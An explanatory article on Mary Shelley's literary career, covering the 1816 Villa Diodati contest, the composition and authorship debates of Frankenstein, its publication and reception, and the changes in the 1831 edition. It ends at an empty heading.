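# Mary Shelley's literary career: the Villa Diodati summer, Frankenstein and the later works

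## What happened at the Villa Diodati in the summer of 1816?

Mary Shelley (1797–1851) was an English novelist, best known for *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus*. She published it anonymously in London on 1 January 1818, when she was twenty, and issued a revised text in 1831. Her later novels include *The Last Man* (1826). *Frankenstein* began as her entry in a ghost-story contest that Lord Byron proposed in June 1816 at the Villa Diodati, which he had rented above Lake Geneva. Most popular accounts of the contest draw on one she published fifteen years later. Surviving papers from 1816 support some of her account but are hard to reconcile with the rest.

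### The party, the weather and the book

In June 1816 Mary Shelley was still Mary Godwin. Her father, William Godwin, was a radical philosopher and novelist. Her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, had written *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* and died eleven days after giving birth to her. At sixteen Mary eloped to the Continent with the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley, who was already married. They married in December 1816, after his wife's suicide. Mary was interested in science before she used it in fiction. The editor Charles E. Robinson, who compiled the Shelley-Godwin Archive's *Frankenstein Chronology*, cites her journal entry for 28 December 1814, the day she heard Garnerin lecture on electricity, gases and the phantasmagoria, a magic-lantern show of ghosts.

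Mary and Percy Shelley reached Geneva in mid-May 1816 with their baby son and her stepsister, Claire Clairmont, who was pregnant by Byron. Byron, recently separated from his wife and already famous across Europe, arrived later that month. He brought his physician, John William Polidori, a twenty-year-old with an Edinburgh medical degree who hoped to be a writer. The Shelley party rented the Maison Chapuis, near the lake. On 10 June Byron and Polidori moved into the Villa Diodati, about eight minutes' walk away, and the two households spent many evenings together.

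The weather was dreadful in 1816, commonly called the "year without a summer". Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, had erupted in April 1815, and the sulphur it threw into the upper atmosphere dimmed the sun and cooled much of the northern hemisphere the following year. On 1 June Mary wrote home about thunderstorms grander than any she had seen before, with lightning over the Jura mountains. She later had Victor Frankenstein witness a very similar storm.

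The novel opens with Robert Walton, an English explorer sailing for the North Pole, whose crew rescues a half-dead man from the Arctic ice. The man is Victor Frankenstein of Geneva. He tells Walton that as a student at Ingolstadt he built a living being out of dead matter and fled from it in disgust. The creature, unnamed in the book, learned to speak and read by spying on a family of cottagers, the De Laceys, and their Arabian guest Safie. When they too drove him off, he turned to revenge and killed Victor's young brother. Victor agreed to make him a mate but destroyed the half-finished body, and the creature killed Victor's friend Henry Clerval and, on Victor's wedding night, his bride Elizabeth. Victor has pursued the creature north ever since, and he dies on Walton's ship.

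### The contest as she remembered it

Mary Shelley gave the fullest account of the ghost story contest in her *Author's Introduction* to the revised edition of *Frankenstein*. She dated it 15 October 1831, and scholars usually call it the 1831 Introduction. She wrote that rain kept the party indoors for days at a time, and that they came across some volumes of ghost stories translated from German into French. This was *Fantasmagoriana*, a two-volume collection that Jean-Baptiste Benoît Eyriès had published in Paris in 1812. Byron then proposed that each of them write a ghost story.

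Mary Shelley counted four writers. Byron began a tale about a nobleman who dies in a Muslim graveyard and was to return as a vampire, but he dropped it. His publisher printed the fragment in 1819 at the end of the poem *Mazeppa*. Percy Shelley started a story, now lost, based on his early life. She remembered that Polidori had a terrible idea about a skull-headed lady who had peeped through a keyhole, and did not know what to do with her. Polidori said instead that the story he began that summer was *Ernestus Berchtold*, a novel he published in 1819, which has no such lady. He also turned Byron's abandoned idea into *The Vampyre*, which a London magazine printed in April 1819 under Byron's name.

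Mary could think of nothing. Every morning the others asked whether she had a story, and she had to say no. Then Byron and Percy Shelley had a late-night conversation, to which she was "a devout but nearly silent listener". They discussed the nature of the principle of life, and whether anyone would ever discover it and learn to pass it on. They talked about Erasmus Darwin, the physician and poet, who had supposedly kept a piece of vermicelli in a glass case until it began to move by itself. (She noted that she was reporting what people then said about Darwin, not what he had done.) They also discussed galvanism, the use of electric current to make dead muscle move. They speculated that a corpse might be revived that way, or that someone might make the parts of a creature, join them and warm them into life.

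By her own account, Mary went to bed after midnight and neither slept nor quite thought. With her eyes shut, she saw a pale student kneeling beside the thing he had put together, and a man's figure, stretched out, stirring as "some powerful engine" worked. The student ran away, slept, and woke to find the thing holding back his bed curtains and looking at him. She opened her eyes in fright and saw the dark parquet floor and moonlight coming through the closed shutters. After a while she realized that what had terrified her would terrify others. In the morning she announced that she had a story, and she began it with the words "It was on a dreary night of November". In the published novel, that sentence opens the chapter in which the creature comes to life, well into the first volume.

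### What Polidori wrote down at the time

Mary Shelley's journal for June 1816 is lost. *The Diary of Dr. John William Polidori* (1911), edited by the doctor's nephew William Michael Rossetti, is the best check on her memory. Polidori's sister Charlotte copied the diary, left out what she thought improper and destroyed the original, and Polidori got the date wrong by two days in late June. But he wrote it at the time, and his entries for the most important week are as follows.

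| June 1816 | What Polidori noted |
|---|---|
| 10 | Moves into the villa with Byron; the Shelley party comes to tea and talks until eleven |
| 11 | Percy Shelley spends the evening with them |
| 12 and 13 | Polidori goes to dances in Geneva and sleeps there both nights; thunder and lightning on the 13th |
| 14 | The Shelley party calls in the evening |
| 15 | All agree that Polidori's play is worth nothing; he and Percy Shelley then talk about "principles", and whether man is merely an instrument |
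| 16 | The Shelley party dines and sleeps at the villa |
| 17 | Everyone but Polidori has begun a ghost story |
| 18 | Polidori begins his; after midnight Byron recites Coleridge's *Christabel* and Percy Shelley runs shrieking from the room |
| 22 | Byron and Percy Shelley leave to tour the lake by boat |

Polidori's entry for 17 June is hard to reconcile with Mary's account because it implies that she had already begun a story. He is unlikely to have misdated it, since Byron put the same date at the head of his own fragment. Most books date Byron's proposal to 16 June, when the whole company stayed overnight at the house. If that is right, Mary had only one night without an idea, not the series of embarrassing mornings she described. Rossetti supposed that she had begun a different story by the 17th and then gave it up for *Frankenstein*, but nobody has found a trace of it.

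Robinson, in the Shelley-Godwin Archive chronology, leaves three starting dates open. Byron may have made his proposal before 15 June, which would allow for the days of delay Mary described. He may have made it on the 15th, in which case the talk about "principles" could be the conversation she remembered, with Polidori's part in it misattributed to Byron. Or he may have made it on the 16th, after that talk. Before the 15th, Polidori was at the villa with the whole Shelley party on only two evenings, the 10th and the 14th, so an earlier proposal must date from one of these unless Byron made it in Polidori's absence. The 10th would leave Mary most of a week without an idea, while the 14th would leave two or three mornings, about the fewest her wording allows.

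Accounts also differ on how many people took part in the contest. In the unsigned 1818 Preface to *Frankenstein*, which Percy Shelley wrote in Mary's voice, three people agree to write: the author and two friends, who then leave on a journey through the Alps and forget their ghost stories. The friends must be Byron and Percy Shelley, which leaves out Polidori. The anonymous writer who introduced *The Vampyre* in 1819 also counted three, but named Byron, Polidori and Mary. In 1831 Mary counted four. None of these accounts includes Claire Clairmont, although Polidori's "all but me", taken literally, would cover her. Robinson thinks she may have taken part. In October 1817 Percy Shelley offered a book of hers to two publishers, who refused it. She may have started it at Geneva, but it has not survived.

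### Did she make it up?

In the 1960s the critic James Rieger argued that almost nothing in the 1831 Introduction could be believed. He compared Mary's summaries of the stories in *Fantasmagoriana* with the book itself, which was so rare that hardly any commentator had opened it. Her summaries differed from the French text, although she had told her readers that the incidents were as fresh in her mind as if she had read them yesterday. She described a faithless lover who embraces his bride and finds in his arms the ghost of the woman he deserted. In the French, the ghost is a lady whom another man had deserted two or three centuries before. She also described a spectre in full armour advancing up an avenue by moonlight, whereas Eyriès's ghost wears a grey cloak and reaches the children's beds unseen and unheard.

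Rieger then reconstructed the week. He inferred that 14 June was dry because Polidori spent most of it on horseback, and that it was pouring on the 16th because the Shelleys stayed the night rather than walk eight minutes home. Since rain had set the party reading ghost stories, he dated Byron's proposal to that evening. He identified the conversation about the principle of life as the one Percy Shelley had with Polidori on the 15th. Polidori was a trained doctor who had written his thesis on sleepwalking, a subject that people then connected with animal magnetism and, through that, with electricity. Rieger placed Mary's waking dream on the same night as the conversation. By this reckoning, she had the idea before anyone asked for a ghost story and began writing on the 17th with everybody else.

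The part about Polidori is persuasive. He was better equipped than Byron to discuss reanimating corpses, and Rossetti had already noticed the resemblance between the two conversations. But this is not proof, because Mary wrote that such conversations were "many and long", and a debate over whether man is an instrument need not have touched on galvanism. Mary had also left Polidori out of a journal entry of October 1822, in which she recalled the nightly talk at Diodati as entirely between Percy Shelley and Byron, while she was too timid to join in. So she did not invent that version for the 1831 edition, though Polidori's diary shows that it was never quite accurate.

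The argument from the weather is much weaker. Polidori walked home through thunder on the 13th, and Mary had been writing about storms since the start of the month, so the party had reason to stay indoors and read ghost stories on several evenings before the 16th. Mary's mistakes about the German tales show that she was too sure of her memory for detail, but they don't show that she invented the evening of the reading, because people misremember the plots of books they read fifteen years ago.

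Blaschke (2011), in *Frankenstein's moon*, described how Donald Olson, a physicist at Texas State University, and four colleagues used astronomy to date Mary's dream from the moonlight in her bedroom. They went to Geneva in August 2010, surveyed the villa and the slope behind it, and calculated that the moon could have cleared the hillside and shone into her window just before two in the morning on 16 June. They dated the dream to between two and three that morning, a few hours after Polidori's talk about principles, and Byron's proposal to between 10 and 13 June. The calculation also rules out a rival chronology in which Byron made his proposal on the 16th and Mary had her idea on the 22nd, because by then there was no moonlight at the right hour.

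Olson saw no reason to doubt her, but the evidence from the moon is too weak to support that conclusion. His method assumes that she remembered the moonlight correctly, and a writer might easily add moonlight to a ghostly bedroom; she seems to have done something similar with the armoured spectre. Still, the survey shows that her story passes a test it could have failed. Olson and Rieger put the dream on the same night but disagree about whether Byron had already made his proposal. As Olson told Blaschke, no letter or diary gives a date for the proposal. An early proposal, around the 10th, is the most likely of the three because it is compatible with nearly all of her account and nearly all of Polidori's.

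The dream is known only from Mary's account. Percy Shelley's 1818 Preface mentions the rain, the wood fire and the German stories, but not the dream. A possible earlier trace appears in a parody about Byron's circle at Geneva, published by the satirist William Hone in July 1819, in which "shuddering Sh—y" sees Frankenstein in a horrid dream. Hone may have picked up gossip about Mary, or he may equally have garbled the tale of Percy Shelley's fit during a reading of *Christabel*, a story printed with *The Vampyre* three months earlier.

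### The story she wrote that summer

Mary Shelley kept working on whatever she had begun in mid-June 1816. In August 1818, while away from her, Percy Shelley wrote that he hoped his absence would be as fruitful as it had been at Geneva, which places her at work during his boat tour of 22 to 30 June 1816. Her surviving journal resumes on 21 July, the day she, Percy and Claire Clairmont set out for Chamonix, below Mont Blanc. On 24 July torrential rain stopped them on the way up Montanvert, the height above the Mer de Glace glacier. Back at their hotel, she noted "write my story", the earliest direct reference to *Frankenstein* in her surviving journals.

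Mary Shelley used the excursion in *Frankenstein*. Victor travels to Chamonix with his family, torrential rain keeps the others at the inn, and he climbs Montanvert alone and meets the creature on the ice. Her journal has more entries of "write" through August. On 21 August she and Percy Shelley talked about the story, probably about making it longer, since she later credited him with urging her to expand it. By 26 October Percy was calling it her "book".

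No manuscript of the summer story survives, so its length has to be inferred. Mary remembered planning only a few pages. Robinson (1996), in *Introduction to The Frankenstein Notebooks*, argued that the story was longer, based on the Draft, the manuscript of the full novel that Mary wrote over the following autumn, winter and spring. Some of her slips there look like copying errors. Twice she wrote "Myrtella" for Elizabeth, weeks after settling on the new name, and the natural explanation is that she was copying an older text. Clerval likewise starts out as "Carignan". At one point she seems to have miscopied two sentences, struck them out and copied them again. Many of the early chapters are also unusually clean and well punctuated for first drafts, and the chapter that begins on the dreary night of November is among the cleanest.

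Robinson inferred from this that the story already included Victor's youth in Geneva, his studies at Ingolstadt, the making of the creature, the murder of his little brother and the journey to Chamonix, and perhaps much more in outline. In the chronology he favoured a length of thirty to fifty pages or more. He acknowledged how much of this was guesswork, since the lost text may have been short and slight, and the clean chapters may descend from rough sheets that never formed a whole.

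Robinson was more confident about what the summer story lacked. He found no persuasive sign in the manuscripts that Walton was in it, and Mary's reading in October and November 1816, which included Russian travels and old sea voyages, fits with her inventing an Arctic explorer then. Safie came later still, first appearing under the name Maimouna in a very long chapter that Mary finished by 5 December. The surviving pages from that part of the Draft are full of inserts and changed names. If Robinson is right, the summer story had neither Walton's voyage, which now frames Victor's confession, nor Safie, the Arabian guest whose lessons teach the creature to speak.

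## How did the story become a published novel, and how much of it did Percy Shelley write?

Mary Shelley turned the summer story into a novel in about nine months, between August or September 1816 and mid-May 1817. Her journal records much of the work day by day, and most of the Draft survives, with Percy Shelley's corrections on almost every page. Scholars disagree about how significant those corrections are, and a few people believe he wrote the whole book.

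### Nine months of writing

Mary wrote the Draft in two hard-covered notebooks. The first is made of continental paper, so she probably bought it in or near Geneva before the party left for England at the end of August. She ruled a pencil margin down its pages to leave room for revisions. Her journal has "write" every day from 18 to 25 October, when she was living in Bath and probably drafting Walton's letters.

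On 27 October she entered "Write Ch. 3½" and then changed the 3 to a 2. According to Robinson's chronology in the Shelley-Godwin Archive, she had decided that Victor needed more science before he reached university. She wrote six extra pages to open chapter 3 and then moved them to an earlier chapter. On 28 October she read the introduction to a chemistry book by Sir Humphry Davy, the leading English chemist of the time. She continued reading Davy until 4 November, apparently for these pages and the chapter on Victor's studies at Ingolstadt. Some of the novel's science therefore came from her reading that autumn, months after the conversations at Diodati.

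By 20 November Mary had reached page 137 and the end of the story of Justine, the family servant who hangs for the murder of Victor's little brother. On 5 December she wrote to Percy that she had finished chapter 4, "a very long one & I think you would like it". This was the Safie chapter, the fourth of the second volume.

Ten days later the Shelleys heard that Percy's first wife had drowned herself, and Mary probably wrote no more that month. She worked for about a week in January. Percy's lawsuit over the custody of his older children and a move to Marlow, in Buckinghamshire, followed, and she seems to have left the book alone until 18 March. At Marlow she wrote "every day" and finished the Draft by 9 April. She spent 10 to 17 April correcting it, began the Fair Copy on the 18th and finished it by 13 May.

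The Fair Copy was the clean text that publishers would read and printers would work from. Robinson calculated that it filled about eleven thin notebooks. The two that partly survive had 48 pages each, and their page numbers nearly match those of the first edition, whose three volumes total 529 pages. Eleven such notebooks would hold 528 pages, though he admitted that this match was too perfect, since the Shelleys made further changes in proof. According to the Shelley-Godwin Archive's online guide to the manuscripts, *Frankenstein, or the Modern Prometheus*, the surviving leaves of the Draft cover 87 per cent of the published text and those of the Fair Copy only about 12 per cent.

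The novel's structure also changed at this stage, from two volumes and 33 chapters in the Draft to three volumes and 23 chapters in the first edition. Publishers preferred three volumes because circulating libraries, which lent books for a fee, could hire them out separately. Caroline Gonda, writing in the London Review of Books, thought the story lost something in the change. In the Draft, a chapter ends with the creature's threat to be with Victor on his wedding night, but in print the threat comes mid-chapter. The Draft's second volume also opens with the creature starting to tell his own story. Nobody knows whether Mary or Percy decided on the new arrangement.

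### What Percy Shelley changed

Robinson inferred from the different pens and inks that Percy read the chapters as Mary finished them and then went through both notebooks again, probably in April. Much of his work was ordinary editing, such as correcting spelling and punctuation, changing "that" to "which", and making plain phrases more formal, so that "my children are out" became "my children are from home". Sometimes he added whole sentences. In Elizabeth's letter to Victor about Justine, he inserted a short passage on how much better Geneva treats its servants than France or England does. Gonda noted in the London Review of Books that Victor, who grew up in Geneva, would hardly need to be told this.

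Percy also gave the creature more complicated feelings. In Mary's draft, the creature watches old De Lacey comfort his daughter and says he felt "my own hard nerves move". Percy crossed this out and pencilled in a description of mixed pain and pleasure, unlike anything the creature had known from hunger, cold, warmth or food. Mary accepted some of his pencilled words by inking over them, but not all.

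Estimates of Percy's share have grown as editors have seen more of the manuscript. E. B. Murray, who worked from only part of it in 1978, credited him with a "thousand or so" words. Robinson, who transcribed all the surviving pages for his 1996 edition, raised the figure to more than 4,000. In *The Original Frankenstein*, his 2008 edition for general readers, he estimated at least 4,000 to 5,000 of the novel's 72,000 words, or roughly 6 to 7 percent.

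An exact count of Percy's words is impossible, partly because his handwriting and Mary's are so alike that Robinson was sometimes unsure who had written a word. The larger difficulty is deciding what to count. On one page Percy changed Mary's "source of amusement" to "source of observation & amusement", which plainly added two words. On the same page he changed her "that" to "which", and it is unclear whether that counts as a third. Elsewhere he turned her "men" into "fishermen", changed tenses, and struck out words without replacing them. Mary sometimes rewrote a passage he had revised, starting from his version.

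The manuscript also can't show everything Percy contributed. Mary used his diary of the boat tour with Byron almost word for word for Victor and Elizabeth's crossing to Evian on their wedding night, so he composed that passage even if the handwriting is hers. The corrected proofs are lost too, and in September 1817, tired and three weeks after the birth of her daughter Clara, Mary sent him one with "carte blanche" to alter it. The figure of 4,000 to 5,000 words is therefore a minimum.

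One note Percy wrote in the margin of the Draft has caused more confusion than all his small changes: "I think the journey to England ought to be Victor's proposal". Victor goes to Britain to make a mate for the creature, and in 1974 James Rieger claimed that the journey and its purpose were Percy's idea. Other critics repeated the claim. Robinson showed that the journey was already in Mary's text when Percy wrote the note. The creature had asked for a mate, and Victor had promised to make one and resolved to do it abroad. In her version, Victor's father casually suggested the trip as a holiday. Percy wanted Victor to lead his father to the idea, so that Victor would seem more in control of his own fate.

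Mary agreed and rewrote the scene. She wrote part of the new text on a slip torn from a letter of her father's, postmarked 9 April 1817, which dates the revision to the week or so when she was correcting the Draft. The suggestion was a good one about motive, of the kind an editor might make, and it didn't change the plot.

For unknown reasons, Percy wrote out the last 12¾ pages of the Fair Copy himself, and he embellished Mary's Draft more freely than she did when she copied. These pages contain the creature's farewell over Victor's body. The critic Marie-Hélène Huet credited Percy with the creature's promise to collect his funeral pile, but the sentence is in the Draft in Mary's hand, and Percy only touched it up. Mary later copied his pages out again. Robinson thought she did so before August 1817, when the manuscript went to Charles Ollier, Percy's publisher, who would have recognised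 his handwriting.

Percy also wrote the 1818 Preface. The main evidence is Mary's statement in 1831 that, as far as she could recollect, it was entirely his. She had little reason to credit him with a piece that everybody would otherwise have taken for hers. Her journal for 14 May 1817 has the words "write Preface—Finis", which suggest that she wrote one herself, but the printed preface was dated September 1817 when it reappeared in 1831. Most likely, she drafted one in May and they later replaced it with his.

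### The case for Percy as author

Phyllis Zimmerman rejected Mary's authorship in 1998, and John Lauritsen, an independent scholar, argued in a 2007 book that *Frankenstein* was Percy's work alone. Lauritsen (2018) restated his case in *The True Author of Frankenstein*, beginning with style. After reading Mary's letters, journals, stories and major novels, he found her prose "flaccid, sentimental, verbose, clumsy" and saw in it none of the imagination or learning of *Frankenstein*. He thought any good reader would recognise Percy's writing by comparing *Frankenstein* with his two youthful novels, *Zastrozzi* and *St. Irvyne*.

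Lauritsen also offered some circumstantial evidence. The novel names Wordsworth and Coleridge when it quotes them but prints part of Percy's poem "Mutability" without naming him, which Lauritsen took as a hint that the poem and novel had the same author. Victor's journey to Chamonix closely follows a letter Percy wrote to his friend Thomas Love Peacock. Lauritsen considered love between men a central theme of the book, and suggested that Percy attributed the book to his wife because he feared it revealed too much about him.

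Lauritsen's best argument concerns the handwriting. Mary often copied for Percy. In 1819 she wrote out *Prometheus Unbound* for the press, and he then seems to have corrected her copy. If Percy wrote the novel, the manuscript could therefore still be in her hand with corrections in his, and the 4,000 words would be his last changes to his own work. Lauritsen also argues that "write" in her journal need not mean "compose". On 13 July 1817 she noted that Percy was translating Aeschylus "and I write it".

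He is right that handwriting alone doesn't prove who composed a sentence, as the Evian passage shows. Robinson inferred a lost summer story from copying slips in the Draft, but those slips alone don't show who wrote the older text. In much of the Draft, though, the writer is clearly making up a story. In the rewritten pages about the Arabian guest, Mary changed the guest's name from Maimouna to Amina, then started again and settled on Safie. Robinson found no sign in any of the notebooks that either Shelley was taking dictation.

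Percy's note about the journey to England is even harder for Lauritsen to explain. If Percy had been revising his own novel, he would have had no need to tell his copyist what he thought should happen and leave her to write the new scene. Mary's letter of 5 December raises the same difficulty, since she would hardly have told Percy that he might like a chapter he had written himself.

Percy's private remarks are better evidence than his denials to publishers, because he was keeping a secret and sometimes lied to them. In October 1816 he wrote "Mary writes her book" in the journal the couple shared. In August 1817 he told their friend Marianne Hunt that "Poor Mary's book" had come back with a refusal. If Lauritsen is right, the couple must have kept up the pretence in their own journal, and in letters to each other, more than a year before publication.

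Suddaby and Ross (2026) tested the argument from style statistically. Their study, *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, first published in *Digital Scholarship in the Humanities* in 2023, compared the 1818 text with books by nine writers. They used all six of Mary's other novels (counting the novella *Mathilda*), Percy's two, and novels by her parents, Walter Scott, Peacock and others. They treated Percy's poetry as a separate candidate.

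Their main method, called Delta, relies on very common words such as "the", "of" and "but", which every writer uses at slightly different rates, whatever the subject. The program pools each candidate's known works and calculates each common word's share of the text. It then calculates the same shares for the disputed book and combines the differences into a single distance for each candidate. The smaller the distance, the more likely that candidate is the author. This avoids the problem of the copyist, because a faithful copy preserves the author's habits.

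In a comparison using 200 common words, *Frankenstein*'s stylistic distance was 0.642 from Mary's other fiction, 0.840 from Godwin's, 0.938 from Percy's novels and 1.027 from his poetry. Mary's fiction was the closest match at every setting tested. To check the method, the researchers removed books of known authorship one at a time and used it to identify who wrote each one. It was right for 96 per cent of them, and its only error was attributing a Peacock novel to Scott.

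A second method, which looks for a boundary between one author's texts and another's, also attributed *Frankenstein* to Mary in all 116 versions of the test. But it was right about only 79 per cent of the books whose authors are known, and it wrongly attributed both of Percy's novels to Mary, so Suddaby and Ross advised giving it less weight. A third test compared *Frankenstein* 100 times with one of Mary's books and a random selection of other people's, using half of the language features each time. *Frankenstein* was closer to Mary's book every time, but when the test was run for Percy, it was never closer to his.

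One weakness of the study is that its printed list of 200 words includes "im", "ive" and "stuff", which can hardly have been among the most common words in novels of the period, though the result was the same with three-letter sequences instead of words. The sample of Percy's prose is also small. It contains only two novels, from 1810 and 1811, when he was still in his teens, and he may have written differently at twenty-four. His essays were left out because they were so unlike the novels that including them made the method less accurate. But Lauritsen himself had appealed to those two novels, and the comparison with them counts against his view. The study can't detect a few thousand words of revision, so it doesn't contradict Robinson's count.

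Rieger wondered whether to call Percy an editor or a "minor collaborator". Robinson called him an "able midwife" and thought he had done no more than publishers' editors do for new authors. "Editor" is the better word for his work on the story itself, but unlike most editors, he also wrote the preface, and one scene is based on his diary.

### Finding a publisher

Mary first offered the novel to John Murray, Byron's publisher. On 26 May 1817 she noted that Murray liked it, but three days later she had given up hope because his adviser William Gifford opposed buying it. Murray had returned the manuscript by 18 June. On 3 August Percy sent it to Ollier as the work of "a friend in whom I feel considerable interest", and Ollier refused it within days.

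The next publisher, Lackington, whose list included books on magic, alchemy and ghosts, was willing to print the novel but would not buy the copyright. On 22 August Percy wrote that the author was a friend who was not "at present in England", although Mary was with him at Marlow. He asked for half the profits. In September, after Mary had given birth, he settled for a third.

Lackington published the book on 1 January 1818, in three volumes at 16s. 6d., with a dedication to Godwin and no author's name. Of the 500 copies, the firm gave away 41: six to the author, sixteen to reviewers, eleven to libraries legally entitled to free copies, and eight as a bonus to booksellers who ordered 25. The account in the Shelley-Godwin Archive chronology shows that the firm charged for the other 459.

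| Lackington's account | Amount |
|---|---|
| 459 copies at the trade price of 10s. 6d. | £240 19s. 6d. |
| Less printing and other expenses | £115 18s. 0d. |
| Profit | £125 1s. 6d. |
| Author's third | £41 13s. 10d. |

The author's share comes to about 1s. 10d. for each copy charged, or 11 per cent of the shop price (a pound was twenty shillings, and a shilling twelve pence). The Shelleys also bought ten extra bound copies for £6, which reduced their gain to £35 13s. 10d. Advertisements for the edition were still running in August 1818, so the shops did not sell out at once. That month, though, Peacock went to the races at Egham and reported that everyone there who read books was asking him about *Frankenstein* and its author.

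### What the reviewers guessed

Women commonly published novels anonymously, as Jane Austen did, but reviewers tried to guess who had written them. On 2 January Percy had sent a copy to Walter Scott, then one of the most admired writers in Britain, with a note saying that his only role had been to see the book through the press. Scott reviewed it warmly in the March number of *Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine*. He praised the author's "uncommon powers of poetic imagination" and plain, forcible English, though he found it absurd that the creature could get an education by hiding in a pigsty. He reported that the author was said to be Percy Shelley. The dedication to Godwin and the lines from "Mutability" may have helped mislead him.

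The *British Critic* came closer to identifying the author in April. Its reviewer found considerable power in the book but thought the author had abused it, and he hinted at a family connection with Godwin. He had heard that the writer was a woman, which he thought made the novel's main fault worse. He suggested that she had forgotten "the gentleness of her sex" and dismissed the novel without further comment.

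Scott had meant to write for the *Quarterly Review*, but *Blackwood's* asked him first, and the *Quarterly* gave the book to John Wilson Croker, a Tory politician. In his review, published in June, Croker called it "a tissue of horrible and disgusting absurdity" and wondered whether the author was as mad as his hero, but admitted that the writer had some talent. He named nobody, but assumed that the author was a man and a disciple of Godwin. Godwin, who had feared that the *Quarterly* might print names, wrote to Mary in relief that the article was "very innocent".

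By then the Shelleys were in Italy. On 14 June 1818 Mary wrote to thank Scott for his review and to correct him, because she did not want him to think Percy "guilty of a juvenile attempt of mine". She explained that she had left her name off because she was so young when she wrote the book, and out of respect for those from whom she had the name. Only a few friends knew she was the author. Suddaby and Ross note that a French translation of 1821 was the first edition to credit her. An English edition naming her followed in 1823.

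## What did Mary Shelley change in the 1831 edition, and what did she say the book meant?

Richard Brinsley Peake's play *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein* led to the 1823 edition of the novel. The play opened at the English Opera House in London on 28 July 1823 and ran for 37 performances. The day after it opened, Godwin wrote to Mary that he had ordered 500 copies of the novel and that she would have all the profits. They went on sale on 11 August, in two volumes at 14s., with her name on the title page.

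Mary was returning from Italy, where Percy Shelley had drowned in July 1822. She reached London on 25 August and saw the play four days later. In a letter to the writer Leigh Hunt, quoted in the Shelley-Godwin Archive chronology, she said she had come back to find herself famous. The playbill amused her because it had a blank where the creature's name should be. She thought Peake had managed the story badly, but she admired how T. P. Cooke, who played the creature, groped for support and tried to grasp at the sounds he heard. Peake had made the creature mute, so the play left out the long speeches he makes in his own defence in the novel.

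Grande, in *Reading Frankenstein in 1818*, calls the play *Presumption* the forerunner of countless stage and screen versions. At least fifteen plays borrowed from the novel between 1823 and 1826. London theatres held 1,500 people or more, and a seat could cost as little as a shilling, while the first two English editions of the novel totalled only a thousand copies. Gonda, in the London Review of Books, quotes the historian William St Clair, who judged that one night of any *Frankenstein* play reached more people than the book did in ten or twenty years.

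### A second edition and a third

Godwin's edition differs from the first in about 120 words. The editor Nora Crook thinks the changes are almost certainly his, because he had little chance to consult his daughter before she left Italy. Mary kept most of them in 1831, so the later text contains some of her father's wording as well as her husband's.

She had meanwhile been correcting the book herself. By July 1823 she had given her marked copy of the first edition to a Mrs Thomas, a friend in Genoa. She may have started marking it in Naples in December 1818, when she wrote "Correct Frankenstein" in her journal. At the end of the second chapter she noted that if there were ever another edition she would rewrite the first two chapters, because the incidents were "tame and ill arranged" and the language was sometimes childish. Godwin did not use this copy for his edition.

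In February 1831 Mary Shelley asked Charles Ollier, who had turned Frankenstein down in 1817, whether his new employers, Henry Colburn and Richard Bentley, would publish it in their Standard Novels, a series of cheap one-volume reprints. They bought the copyright for £30, the last money she or her family made from the book. According to the London Review of Books, the firm required its authors to revise their novels and write new introductions, partly because this created a new copyright.

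The revised *Frankenstein* came out on 31 October 1831, in the same volume as the first part of Schiller's *The Ghost-Seer*. It had two engravings by Theodor von Holst, the novel's earliest illustrations according to the exhibition page *About This Book*. Colburn and Bentley printed 4,020 copies at 6s., compared with 500 at 16s. 6d. for the 1818 edition. By the end of August 1832 they had sold 3,170 and made a profit of £68. They printed from stereotype plates, metal casts of the set type that let a publisher reprint a book without resetting the type. Further printings followed in 1832, 1839 and 1849. Most editions reproduced the 1831 text until the late twentieth century.

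### "No portion of the story"

At the end of the 1831 Introduction, Mary said that her alterations were mainly of style. She had "changed no portion of the story" and added no new ideas or circumstances, and nearly all the changes came at the beginning of the first volume. James (2018), in *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831*, compared the texts and listed 44 places with major changes. More than half are in the first volume, but a good many are in the other two. Some of the largest are these:

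| | 1818 text | 1831 text |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth | Victor's cousin | A Milanese nobleman's orphan, whom Victor's mother finds living with peasants near Lake Como |
| The death of Victor's mother | She visits Elizabeth, who is already recovering from a fever, and catches it | She nurses Elizabeth through the worst of the fever, saves her and dies |
| Victor's brother Ernest | Elizabeth wants him to be a farmer | He wants to be a soldier |
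| Clerval | He studies oriental languages as a pastime | He plans a career in the East and hopes to assist European colonisation and trade |
| Justine in prison | Elizabeth denounces capital punishment | Elizabeth's speech is gone, and Justine tells her to submit to the will of Heaven |

The plot hardly changes, and the same people die in the same order. If by "the story" Mary meant the plot, her claim to have left it unchanged is nearly true. But the heroine has different parents, which is a new circumstance. Robinson noted that many teachers and students treat the 1818 and 1831 texts as two different novels.

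She also added a chapter about Victor's childhood. His parents are now devoted to each other and to him, and deeply conscious of what they owe to the being they have brought into the world. This makes Victor look worse, because they showed him how to treat a being he had brought to life, and he ignored their example. His mother also jokingly promises him a "pretty present" and gives him Elizabeth. He takes this literally and regards Elizabeth as his property.

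### The tree struck by lightning

Mary wrote the lightning scene three times. In the first version in the Draft, the fourteen-year-old Victor sees lightning destroy a tree. Clerval says that the fairies and giants are at war, Elizabeth tries to draw the storm, and Victor takes up chemistry and makes little earthquakes. Mary cut these responses when she reworked Victor's scientific education in October 1816.

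In the 1818 text, Victor is fifteen and asks his father what thunder and lightning are. His father tells him about electricity, builds a small electrical machine and flies a kite to draw the current from the clouds, as Benjamin Franklin had done. This ends Victor's faith in the alchemists and magicians he has been reading. His father then wants him to attend lectures on natural philosophy, as people then called the physical sciences. An accident keeps Victor away until the course is nearly over, and the one lecture he hears, about potassium and boron, baffles him. He gives up the subject in disgust.

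In the 1831 edition, a man "of great research in natural philosophy" who is staying with the family, rather than Victor's father, explains a new theory of electricity and galvanism. Victor loses faith in the alchemists, as in the earlier edition, but now he also decides that nobody can know anything about nature, and he turns to mathematics. Looking back, he imagines that this change was his guardian angel's last attempt to save him. He says it failed because "Destiny was too potent" and her laws had already decreed his destruction.

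Ketterer (1997), in *Frankenstein's "Conversion" from Natural Magic to Modern Science*, found a practical reason for the visitor. In the 1818 edition, Victor says that his family was not scientific, about a page before his father gives an expert demonstration of electricity. An unidentified reader pencilled a complaint about this in the Thomas copy. Mary may or may not have seen the note, but she removed the contradiction by having a visitor explain electricity instead. The added guardian angel and the sentence about destiny were not needed for this correction, and critics have argued mostly about additions like these.

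### Fate, science or style?

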